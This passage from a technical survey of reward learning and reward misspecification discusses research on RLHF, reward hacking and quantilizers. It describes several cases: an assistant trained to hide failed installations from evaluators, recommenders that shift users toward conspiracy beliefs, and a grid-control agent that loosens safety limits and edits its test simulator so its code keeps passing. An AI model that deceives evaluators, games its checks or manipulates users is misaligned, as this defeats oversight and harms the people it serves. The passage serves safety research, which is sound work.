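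The uncertainty matters when the environment changes. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor 2 or floor 3 with equal probability, and arriving at either floor is worth 1. A reward of 101 for floor 2 and −99 for floor 3 has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour. If engineers then change the lift so that it always goes to floor 3, the true reward for taking it is still 1, but the learned one could be −99. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards may depend on the state the agent arrives in, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward for an action whose consequences have changed. Potential shaping alone remains harmless after such a change, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

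Uncertainty about the reward is a concern for developers who learn it in a simulator and use it outside. Data from several environments would reduce this uncertainty, but only if the learner also has an accurate model of how people choose.

### Rational with one goal, or irrational with the opposite goal

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so to infer what a person wants, an agent needs to know how her wishes turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this by a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The agent sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$.

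For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $p$ always picks the best action, $-p$ always picks the worst. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A rational person who maximises a reward $R$ behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who minimises $-R$. A woman who takes an umbrella whenever rain is likely may want to stay dry and choose correctly, or want to get wet and consistently choose wrongly. An agent that adopts the second explanation will try to help her get wet by taking the umbrella away.

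Watching her in more situations won't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them. Any reward can explain her behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

When two theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a program for $(p, R)$ into one for $(-p, -R)$, and the same change turns it back. The shortest programs for the two pairs can therefore differ by only a few bits, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. If the difference were five bits and each extra bit halved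 a theory's probability, the odds would be 32 to 1, and no later observation would change them.

Other explanations are probably simpler than the true one. One is that she wants nothing and follows $\pi$ anyway. Another is that her reward is 1 whenever she does what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise, which makes all her mistakes deliberate. Describing either one takes little more information than describing $\pi$. A realistic account would also have to separate her aims from her biases, for instance by specifying how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, but they present this as a conjecture.

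Inference may still work despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and they don't claim otherwise. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set of them would let an agent infer the rest from data.

If we make the modest assumption that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse, we can infer that the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry. The formula for noisy choices above builds in this assumption. Skalse and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's errors follow a similar formula with a known $\beta$, her policy determines her reward apart from potential shaping and the kind of averaging in the lift example, so the reversed reward no longer fits.

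Systematic errors are harder to correct for. If someone never gets round to saving for retirement, an agent that assumes her errors are random will conclude that she doesn't care about being poor in old age. Differences in how carefully she chooses also distort the trade-offs the agent infers. If she picks the better option 80% of the time in both money and health matters, but is twice as careful with money, then the typical difference in value between her options is half as large for money as for health. An agent that assumes equal care will overrate money relative to health by a factor of two.

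Looking inside the decision process might help reveal an agent's objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that his hand is better. Either motive would explain her call, but the calculation behind it would differ. Reading that calculation in a brain, however, would require knowing what the brain's internal signals stand for.

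The theorem therefore rules out inference methods that make no assumptions about people. Any method built in practice would probably make such assumptions, and more data won't correct errors in them. An agent can also ask the principal what she meant, but her answers are behaviour too, and interpreting them takes similar assumptions.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers first train a language model to imitate human-written text, then usually train it further on human feedback on its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons and train the agent on it. If people see everything and choose according to the noisy-choice formula, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every attempt up to a constant.

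Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people see only part of each attempt. An evaluator then has to guess what happened from what she observed. Let $o$ be her observation of attempt $s$, and $B(s' \mid o)$ the probability she gives to each attempt $s'$ that could have produced it. If each attempt always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns

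$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

This is how good the attempt looks, whereas $G(s)$ is how good it is.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1. A failed installation with the error hidden is worth −2, because the user will waste time looking for the fault. An evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore scores the hidden failure at $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$, which is 0.8 more than the visible one, although it is worth 1 less. RLHF will train the assistant to hide its failures. Hiding them would lower its score only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above one half.

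The general result follows from a short calculation. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate policy $\pi$'s attempts, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. If $J$ is the policy's true expected reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the policy that looks best is worse than the one that is best, it must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call it overjustification when the agent accepts a worse outcome to reduce underestimation, for example by filling the screen with logs to prove that it did the work.

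This can happen even when the evaluator is careful. Her beliefs may have been accurate before training, but training changes the agent's behaviour while her beliefs stay the same. If she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

A more practical remedy is to have the learning method model what the evaluator can see and what she believes. In small experiments, this improved the results. It isn't always enough, because attempts may differ in ways that never affect her feedback. In some environments, the remaining uncertainty allows arbitrarily high regret.

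### Means that pass for ends

Even an evaluator who sees everything can mislead the agent if her judgments mix what she values for its own sake with what she values as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an agent can serve her very badly if it mistakes her means for her ends.

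Their example has three states, which we can picture as stages in a warehouse robot's day. Waiting for an order gives a reward of 0. If the robot tries to move on, each attempt succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ and takes it to a loading ramp, where each step gives a reward of $-1$. From the ramp it can stay put or deliver the parcel, which gives a reward of $M$ and sends it back to waiting.

Let $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 2$. A robot that always moves on waits ten steps on average, then spends one step on the ramp and one on the delivery. It earns $(-1 + 2)/12 \approx 0.083$ per step, which is the optimum. A robot that stays on the ramp forever does worst, earning −1 per step.

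Now let developers learn the reward from people who compare single steps. Someone who sees the robot reach the ramp in one clip and go on waiting in another will tend to prefer the first, because a delivery comes next. Her choice reflects the value of being on the ramp, meaning the reward she expects to follow, but the standard method interprets it as reward for being there. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough such comparisons, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. Setting that constant so that waiting scores 0 gives:

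| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| On the ramp | −1 | 0.83 |
| Delivering | 2 | 1.92 |

The principal's optimal policy earns only 0.23 per step under the learned reward, because the robot spends most of its time waiting. Staying on the ramp earns 0.83. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays on the ramp, and its principal gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this happens whenever $M$ is above about 1.12, and deliveries are worth making only if $M$ is above 1.

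Potential shaping also rewards progress, but without this damage. It adds reward when the robot enters a valuable state and subtracts reward when the robot leaves one, so a robot that stays on the ramp gets no bonus. Under the learned reward, the robot gets a bonus for being on the ramp and never loses it.

When people compare longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of true reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small share of value in this mixture can lead to the worst result, but only in a suitably extreme environment. Their proof for a 10% share uses an $\epsilon$ below about 0.03 and an $M$ above 900. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 2$, the robot gets stuck only if the share exceeds about 64%. The danger is greatest when people can rarely get what they ultimately want but an agent can easily linger at a step on the way.

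Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward fitted to human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute but never cures them, because a cured patient would provide no more reward. A developer would notice and correct that fault, but could easily miss a less obvious one.

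### When the principal's preferences change

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal has one fixed reward, even if nobody can find out what it is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the principal has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$.

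In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates being shown them at −100. If he sees them he becomes a believer, and then he rates each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Taking the score for doing nothing as 0, the total over $H$ steps of always showing them, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step, is

$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)$$

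This is positive for any $H$ above 2, so a system that maximises it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps it equals 800, while the original Bob would rate the same steps at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to this objective, because they add up clicks that users make in whatever state of mind they are in at the time. A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive in Bob's case, but can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

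Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects the original Bob. But if he already believes conspiracy theories when developers learn his reward, the system will keep showing them to him so that he stays a believer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing in many situations. Choosing among them takes more than mathematics, because the same numbers can describe both objectionable and acceptable influence. For example, if Bob dreads exercise until he takes it up and enjoys it from then on, many people would want the agent to encourage him.

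A principal's preferences may change, but her true objective is still well defined if one policy is best by every set of preferences she could come to have. Otherwise, her value and regret have no definite meaning until somebody decides which preferences to judge the outcome by. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then orders a burger a few weeks later. The assistant achieves the best outcome by refusing if her earlier preferences count, or by placing the order if her current ones do. A convergence theorem can apply to either objective, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

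## How wrong can the reward be before pursuing it hurts the principal?

Any reward that developers write or infer will contain some error, so the principal needs to know how much error she can tolerate. The answer depends more on where the errors are and whether the agent can reach them than on their average size.

### A reward that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action in every state. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under each of them. The two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$, so for every policy

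$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi)\right| \le \varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the proxy, which the agent follows. The principal's loss is then

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \left[J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi)\right]$$

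The outer brackets are at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ each. The middle one can't be positive, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under the proxy. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the principal loses at most 2 on a scale that goes up to 100. Averaged over the discounted steps, the loss is at most 0.02 per step, whatever the discount factor. She can lose the full 0.02 if, for example, one job is worth 0.51 per step and another 0.49, the proxy scores both at 0.50, and the agent picks the worse one. She can't lose more than that, even if the world has traps and the agent is far more capable than she is.

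Errors in the agent's model of the world can do much more damage than errors of the same size in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and a trap with a reward of 0. One action is safe and the other leads into the trap with probability $\delta$, but the agent's model confuses the two. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe action earns 100 in total and the risky one about 50. An error of one percentage point in a probability therefore halves the value, whereas an error of 0.01 in every reward reduces it by at most 2%.

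The weakness of the reassuring bound is that it requires the proxy to be accurate in every state, including states that neither the principal nor the developers have ever seen.

### One bad error is enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers can limit only how often the proxy is wrong. In their model, people value each state of the world on a scale from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from theirs in at most a share $\beta$ of the states, and then the agent acts.

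In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction with two approaching trains. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn:

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, including how they rank, but it still causes the crash because it values that state most.

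Cross and colleagues call such values catastrophic if, as the agent gets better at optimising them, human value always falls to the lowest possible level. Suppose people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. Then catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. So any test that lets through a single wrong state lets through a catastrophe. Twenty switches have about a million configurations, and the agent could match human judgement on 99.9999% of them and still aim for the worst one.

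A principal who would be perfectly happy with many states has more protection. If people rate $m$ states at 1 and use at least three different ratings overall, catastrophic values must be wrong about all $m$ of those states and one more, which raises the threshold to $(m+1)/|X|$. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, the agent's values must be wrong about at least 10.1% of states to be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues also prove a version for continuous worlds, where no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out catastrophic values, because they can agree closely with human values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

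These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike isn't natural. To estimate the risk, they would need to know which values training tends to produce. They consider assuming that it favours simple ones, but the estimate would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann also met. The model also assumes that a strong enough agent can reach any state, whereas real signalling hardware might make a crash impossible, however highly the agent valued it.

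### Errors that are rare in the data

Developers usually measure the error of a learned reward on a set of data, such as recorded attempts that people have rated. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data that shows action $a$ in state $s$. The average error is

$$\varepsilon_D = \sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\left|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\right|$$

If every action in every state makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, no single error can exceed $\varepsilon_D/d$. The bound for uniform errors then limits the principal's loss to $2\varepsilon_D/d$ per step.

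If the data stay the same and the average error shrinks to zero, the loss shrinks to zero too. But for any fixed average error, however small, the loss can be nearly total on some data sets, because $d$ may be smaller than $\varepsilon_D$. Fluri, Lang and colleagues established both results for learned rewards in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low test error can therefore reassure the principal only if it is low compared with how often the data show the actions that matter.

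Suppose that half of a robot's deliveries fail whatever it does, and that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. In one recorded attempt out of 10,000, the robot scans a parcel's label at the customer's door and then drives off with the parcel. The learned reward scores this attempt as 1 instead of 0 and is right about everything else. Its average error is 0.0001, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9998. An agent that maximises this learned reward scans the label and drives off with the parcel every time, so the principal's average reward per attempt falls from 0.5 to 0. For the formula to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the developers would have needed an average error of no more than 0.000005.

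Training changed how often the agent did the one thing the reward model misjudged, though the model itself got no worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The definition starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and optimising the proxy can break that correlation. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the reference policy did. The robot's reward meets that definition despite its near-perfect correlation.

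### Can a proxy be safe to raise without limit?

A principal might settle for a simplified reward if raising it never made her worse off. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a reward exists. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

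In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the principal. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the principal, so the rewards are hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as each room is either cleaned or not, with nothing in between, because switching from one set of rooms to another then never raises that reward while lowering the true one.

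This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The first policy scores higher under the true reward, 1.4 to 0.5, but the second scores higher under the proxy, 0.5 to 0.4.

A reward is trivial if it rates all the available policies the same, and a proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities, then a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

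The proof is short if the agent may choose between policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then follow the chosen policy throughout. If two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose some policy's value is halfway from worst to best under the true reward, but 60% of the way under the proxy. A gamble that follows the best policy with probability 55% and the worst one otherwise scores higher than this policy under the true reward and lower under the proxy. The two rewards can avoid such conflicts only if they place every policy at the same point between worst and best. The same conclusion holds for policies that depend only on the current state, but the proof takes more work.

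The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite world, Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to this theorem. The original required only that at least two policies differ in their visit counts, the discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. But if there are just two policies, another reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or rate them equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on one line, as they do for two policies and a third that chooses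 between them by coin toss. The corrected theorem excludes such cases, and the proof is otherwise correct.

These results give little indication of how much harm a proxy does. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere is still hackable unless the two are equivalent, but the principal loses at most 0.02 per step when the agent optimises it. Some conflicts are also harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In earlier experiments they describe, optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

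The theorem shows that a designer can't give an agent a narrow reward for washing dishes and be certain, from the reward alone, that a higher score never means less of anything else she values. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety requires restricting the agent's policies or its optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

### When the reward leaves something out

Many proxies are wrong because the designer left out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The world has $L$ attributes, and the principal's utility $U$ rises with each. A state $s$ is physically possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and raising any attribute raises $C$. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

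Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

To put numbers on it, let revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being at 7 each, and let every floor be 0. If the agent wastes nothing and treats each pair alike, its progress looks like this:

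| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the principal's utility rise together, because revenue is low and takes few resources to increase. Past the midpoint, the losses in the other two attributes outweigh each gain in revenue and engagement. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimisation settles, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its minimum. If any were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

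How bad this gets depends on how low the floors are. Their main theorem assumes that for every level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means that no attribute can run off to infinity inside it. Under this condition, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out and whatever level of utility one names, optimisation ends below that level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, this guarantee of harm fails too.

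Two examples show what the condition requires. Suppose there are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with $x + y \le 0$, and the agent maximises $x$. If the principal's utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, it falls from $-2$ when both attributes are 0 to about $-148$ when $x$ is 5 and $y$ is $-5$, and to about $-22{,}000$ at 10 and $-10$. The condition holds in this case. It fails if her utility is $x + y$, which stays at 0 throughout because every gain in $x$ makes up for the loss in $y$. So the theorem applies to a principal for whom no amount of one good thing can make up for an unlimited loss of another. That describes most people fairly well, though it is less clear how far an actual agent could push the things they care about.

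Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two conditions under which an incomplete proxy is beneficial. If the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute where it was, a suitably chosen proxy measures true utility exactly. But then the agent has to know which attributes to leave alone, and the designer couldn't list those attributes. Alternatively, she can revise the proxy as the world changes. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement add the most utility for the resources they use, so they are the right attributes to reward. If the designer stops the agent when all four attributes reach 5, she gets the full 20. In general, this approach requires an agent that doesn't waste resources and that changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

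A reward that leaves something out need not be disastrous. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic theory of workers with several tasks to an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among different qualities of its work. The evaluation covers only some of these qualities, but the agent has partly absorbed the principal's objective and responds to both. Wang and Huang prove that the agent's division of effort is worth less to the principal than the best possible one, and that qualities the evaluation misses tend to get too little effort.

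In a simple case, though, the loss is modest. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluation measures only one of them. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the principal's objective, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and the total is 5% below the best possible. If it responds almost only to the evaluation, the loss approaches 29%. The agent can do no worse to a quality here than neglect it, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a quality can be driven down to a very low minimum.

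Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will fall behind as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact and each interaction may need its own check. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred. Their result is about the share of qualities that the evaluation covers. If most interactions matter little, that share could become tiny while the principal loses almost nothing.

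### When the reward includes everything but weighs it wrongly

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues report that Neth values Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result but objects that it covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A designer could instead use a proxy that responds to every attribute but combines them more crudely than the principal would. This is a good objection, because a careful designer can list the obvious attributes but still has to guess how much each is worth.

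Cross and colleagues take up this case in a second model. Their tradeoff proxies rise with all the attributes that people care about, but may weigh them differently. They assume that the attributes can only take values within some bounded range. A state is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some tradeoff proxy will push human value down to a level $\eta$ or below exactly when there is a state $s^*$ on the frontier with

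$$U(s^*) \le \eta$$

In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. At least one proxy that rises with both leads it to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

For the recommendation service, the worst states on the frontier have a value of 10 for one attribute and 0 for the other three, so true utility is 10. The service reached 14.1 with a proxy that ignored two attributes, so including every attribute in the proxy isn't enough to protect the principal.

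However, only a badly distorted proxy leaves the service worse off than when it started. With a weighted-sum proxy that gives revenue three times its proper weight, the service ends up at 17.3, below the possible 20 but above the initial 16. With ten times the proper weight, it ends up at 12.8. The theorem shows that the danger doesn't depend on leaving attributes out, which answers Neth's objection, but it covers every proxy that rises with all the attributes, including absurd ones. In this example, the loss from the milder errors a careful designer might make grows gradually with the size of the error.

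A tradeoff proxy at least leads to a state on the frontier, so the agent never destroys something valuable for no gain. Human value can fall to the lowest feasible level only in the unusual case where one possible state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other.

### How much information does a safe reward need?

A designer can usually repair a flaw in a reward once someone spots it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable agent would have too many other flaws to exploit for such repairs to be enough. They calculate a minimum amount of information that a reward must contain to be safe.

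In this model, the true reward $r^*$ depends only on the outcome, and the agent doesn't know it. The designer sends the agent some information about it, from which the agent gets a proxy $\hat r$. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$ measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, and a designer who sends fixed-length messages needs at least that many bits. The agent knows its environment and picks the best policy under the proxy.

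Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two agents. The first knows nothing and acts at random, so it mostly does nothing of consequence. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. It is much worse, because it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Let $\overline V$ be the second agent's average true reward, for the best such arbitrary reward, and $\overline\sigma$ its standard deviation. The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies above $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ and no higher than the value the first agent achieves. Results below $V^\dagger$ count as catastrophic.

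The attainability of an outcome, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, is the probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. If the agent's expected result is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

where $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $D_{KL}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

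A special case explains the formula. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy ranked outcomes at random, that pick would be good, say, 1% of the time. The designer wants at least 50%, so the proxy's top-ranked outcome must be good in at least half of the groups. Improving the odds this much takes a certain amount of information per group, and she has to supply it for each of the million groups.

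For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ of 0.01, the information per group is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

With an attainability of one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. If the designer communicates only by comparing pairs of attempts, and the attempts themselves reveal nothing about her wishes, each answer provides at most one bit, so she needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. That might be expensive for a firm, but it is hardly prohibitive. A language model also learns something about what people want from a far larger body of text.

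Other inputs give very different totals, all with the threshold at 0.5:

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million bits |
| $10^{-100}$ | 1 in a million | 165 million bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

Attainability affects the bound most, because the bound is inversely proportional to it and depends only logarithmically on the baseline. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger totals than these. Their example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software, where an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes. At a threshold of 0.5, the formula yields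 even one terabyte per group only if the baseline is about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. A baseline that small may be right if nearly every possible record is meaningless noise, but nobody has measured it.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learned that a blackout at noon is bad would learn nothing about a blackout a second later. Any useful learned reward generalises better than that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards between cells. The formula is the same, except that it uses the probability of reaching some outcome in the cell. If a capable agent could reach the easiest cell half the time, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five.

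Marklund and colleagues don't expect generalisation to help this much. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, which would make a cell about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That is doubtful for their own example. Any particular record of a grid's operation is attainable only if the weather matches it. But the cell of records without a blackout includes some for every kind of weather, so an agent could reach the cell in nearly all circumstances even if each record in it were almost impossible to reach. The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is unrelated to what the agent can attain, though people often want things that are within reach.

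The bound is only a minimum, however. A reward can contain billions of bits about the principal's wishes and still be wrong about the one outcome a capable agent finds. In the grid example, the agent's reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. A reward learned from ordinary operation would have to generalise correctly to this behaviour, which no operator had tried.

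## Does limiting how hard the agent optimises help?

A designer who can't remove every flaw from a reward can try to stop the agent from searching hard enough to exploit those that remain. The agent then settles for results that score well under that reward instead of seeking the highest score. The principal gives up some of what a maximiser could achieve with a perfect reward, but the flaws in the actual reward do less damage.

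### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this trade-off in a 2016 paper on agents called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $D$ over actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced workers might choose. It ranks these actions by expected proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the workers, and as $q$ shrinks it comes closer to maximising the proxy over everything they might do.

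Within the top fraction, the quantilizer keeps the workers' relative probabilities and scales them up so that they add to one. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which the proxy may ignore completely. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

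With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times what the workers would cause. If the workers would start a fire on one day in a million, the quantilizer starts one on at most one day in 10,000. If they would start one on one day in a hundred, the bound allows a fire every day.

The delivery robot whose learned reward mistakes a scanned label for a delivery shows the trade in numbers. It drives off with the parcel in one recorded run in 10,000. Suppose now that in 1% of runs it phones the customer first, which raises the chance of a successful delivery from 50% to 90%. A quantilizer based on these runs gets the following results:

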